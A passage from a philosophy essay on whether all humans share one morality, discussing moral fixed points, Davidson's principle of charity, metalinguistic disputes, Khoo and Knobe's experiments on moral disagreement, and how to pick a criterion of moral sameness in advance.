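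Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, build specific moral claims into the concept of morality, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. They regard such claims as conceptual truths, true because of the concepts involved, and think any system of moral norms for beings like us must include them. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, similarly defines a morally good act partly by its place in a system that contains almost all of certain fixed points.

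If they are right, a gang that approves of torturing people for being annoying doesn't have an alternative morality. But we can't infer from this how many such gangs exist, just as we can't infer how many men are married from the fact that all bachelors are unmarried. Ana and Ben could also share a few fixed points and still disagree about nearly every theft.

Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, doubts that any substantive moral claim is a conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view implies that error theorists, who think that nothing is right or wrong, have a defective grasp of moral concepts. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, deny that their grasp is defective. An error theorist who says that torture isn't wrong does seem to understand the word "wrong". She thinks it describes nothing, just as an atheist thinks "divine" describes nothing.

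Donald Davidson based his argument for shared values on what it takes to understand other people. A traveler who knows nothing of a language has to work out both what its speakers mean and what they believe. Davidson thought she could do this only by assuming that they are right about most things by her standards, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. He extended the principle to values. If people say "blik" when somebody feeds a child and "blak" when somebody kicks one, she will translate "blik" as "good". If her translations had them consistently praising cruelty and condemning kindness, she should suspect the translations.

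That is sensible advice for translators, but one who revises a translation whenever it attributes strange values to people will never find a society with strange values, even if one exists. The argument also leaves open how much people have to share to understand each other. Ana and Ben understand each other well. We share almost none of a paperclip maximizer's values, but we can still understand it if it has ordinary beliefs about wire and factories and acts sensibly on them.

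### Arguing about how to use a word

A dispute about a word can still be worth having. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people who use a word differently may be disagreeing about how everyone *should* use it. Two sports journalists might know the same facts about a racehorse and still argue about whether it is an athlete, because the answer determines whether it can appear on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Chalmers makes a similar point about astronomers, who agreed about Pluto's size and orbit but had to decide what "planet" should cover.

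Kay and Leo's remaining dispute may be of this kind. If Kay says that the three people who approve of hurting others for fun have no morality, she may be urging everybody else to stop reasoning with them. Yudkowsky's advice about paperclip maximizers makes good sense if we read it as a recommendation not to give up on arguing with a human too soon. Whether that is good advice depends partly on evidence about people, but also on how bad it would be to give up on somebody who could have been persuaded.

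Plunkett and Sundell's view also weakens an inference that Horgan and Timmons rely on, that if two speakers disagree, they mean the same thing. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested a closely related inference, that if two speakers disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken. Participants read about Dylan, who tries out a new knife by stabbing a random passerby. One speaker says that this wasn't morally wrong, and Jim says that it was. The first speaker belongs to Jim's culture, to an Amazonian tribe or to an extraterrestrial species. In the largest of the three experiments, 521 people rated their agreement with one of two statements about the speakers, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

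| Who denies that the stabbing was wrong | "They disagree" | "At least one must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Someone from an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Participants thought that Jim disagreed with the extraterrestrial about as much as with someone from his own culture, but they were much less sure that one of the two had to be wrong. In an earlier experiment with 248 people, Khoo and Knobe asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to reply "No" to the extraterrestrial. The average rating was 5.4, compared with 3.8 for the statement that somebody must be incorrect. A third experiment, with 299 people, repeated this result and added an extraterrestrial who says that Napoleon rode into battle in a helicopter. The two averages for that claim were close, at 5.6 and 5.2, so an odd statement from an extraterrestrial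 isn't enough to produce the gap.

Khoo and Knobe conclude that people can disagree morally even when their claims don't rule each other out. They compare this to an exchange in which one person says "Let's get a coffee" and the other replies "No, let's get a beer", where neither has said anything false. On their account, speakers disagree when they propose incompatible changes to what everyone in the conversation will accept.

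The averages for the extraterrestrial were near the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied a great deal, so many participants did think that somebody had to be wrong. Every moral question was also about the same stabbing. Still, the results suggest that ordinary speakers see a disagreement even where they doubt that either side must be wrong. On Yudkowsky's theory, two people whose moralities differ may think they disagree, but they are mistaken, so his notion of disagreement seems narrower than the ordinary one. The results also make it risky to argue that humans must share a morality because they argue about right and wrong, since participants accepted that Jim could disagree with an extraterrestrial too.

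### Choosing a criterion

Someone still has to choose a criterion of sameness, but that choice only partly settles whether all humans share one morality. A basketball club can decide that "tall" means at least 190 cm, but it can't decide how many of its players are that tall. In the same way, we can decide that sharing a morality means giving the same verdicts, and then have to find out whether people do. The choice becomes a way of cheating if we can change the criterion after seeing the results.

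To prevent this, we should fix the purpose before looking at the results. Chalmers recommends asking what role we want a disputed concept to play instead of what it "really" is, and the right standard of sameness for algorithms similarly depends on what somebody wants to do with them. If Ana's company wants to know whether Ben can take over her cases while she is away, they must reach the same verdicts, which they don't. If it wants to know whether they could usefully discuss a case, it may be enough that they respond to the same reasons, which they do. A defender who picks her purpose after seeing the results can report whichever criterion people happen to meet. If each of five criteria has an independent 30% chance of favoring her, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%.

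We should also say in advance what result would refute the claim, which means deciding what percentage counts as "nearly all" and whom to exclude. Suppose 1,000 people reflect under the agreed conditions, and 40 of them reject a principle that the rest accept. Before anyone asked about morality, doctors had found brain damage in 10 of the 40 and in nobody else. Excluding those 10, 960 of 990 people agree, or about 97%. That supports the unity claim if we had set the threshold at 95%, but refutes it if we had set it at 99%. If a defender also excludes the other 30 as defective *because* they reject the principle, she will always get 100%. Yudkowsky's restriction to "neurologically intact humans" is reasonable only if we can identify those humans without looking at their moral views.

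Finally, the same standard has to apply to humans and everyone else. A criterion that mentions being human fails because it excludes Martians and machines before anyone has examined them. If an AI system doesn't share our morality because it gives a different verdict in one case in twenty, then two people who differ that often in the same cases don't share a morality either. And if Martians have a different morality because, after reflection, they would judge acts by duties and we would judge them by consequences, then two humans who would divide the same way after reflection also have different moralities.
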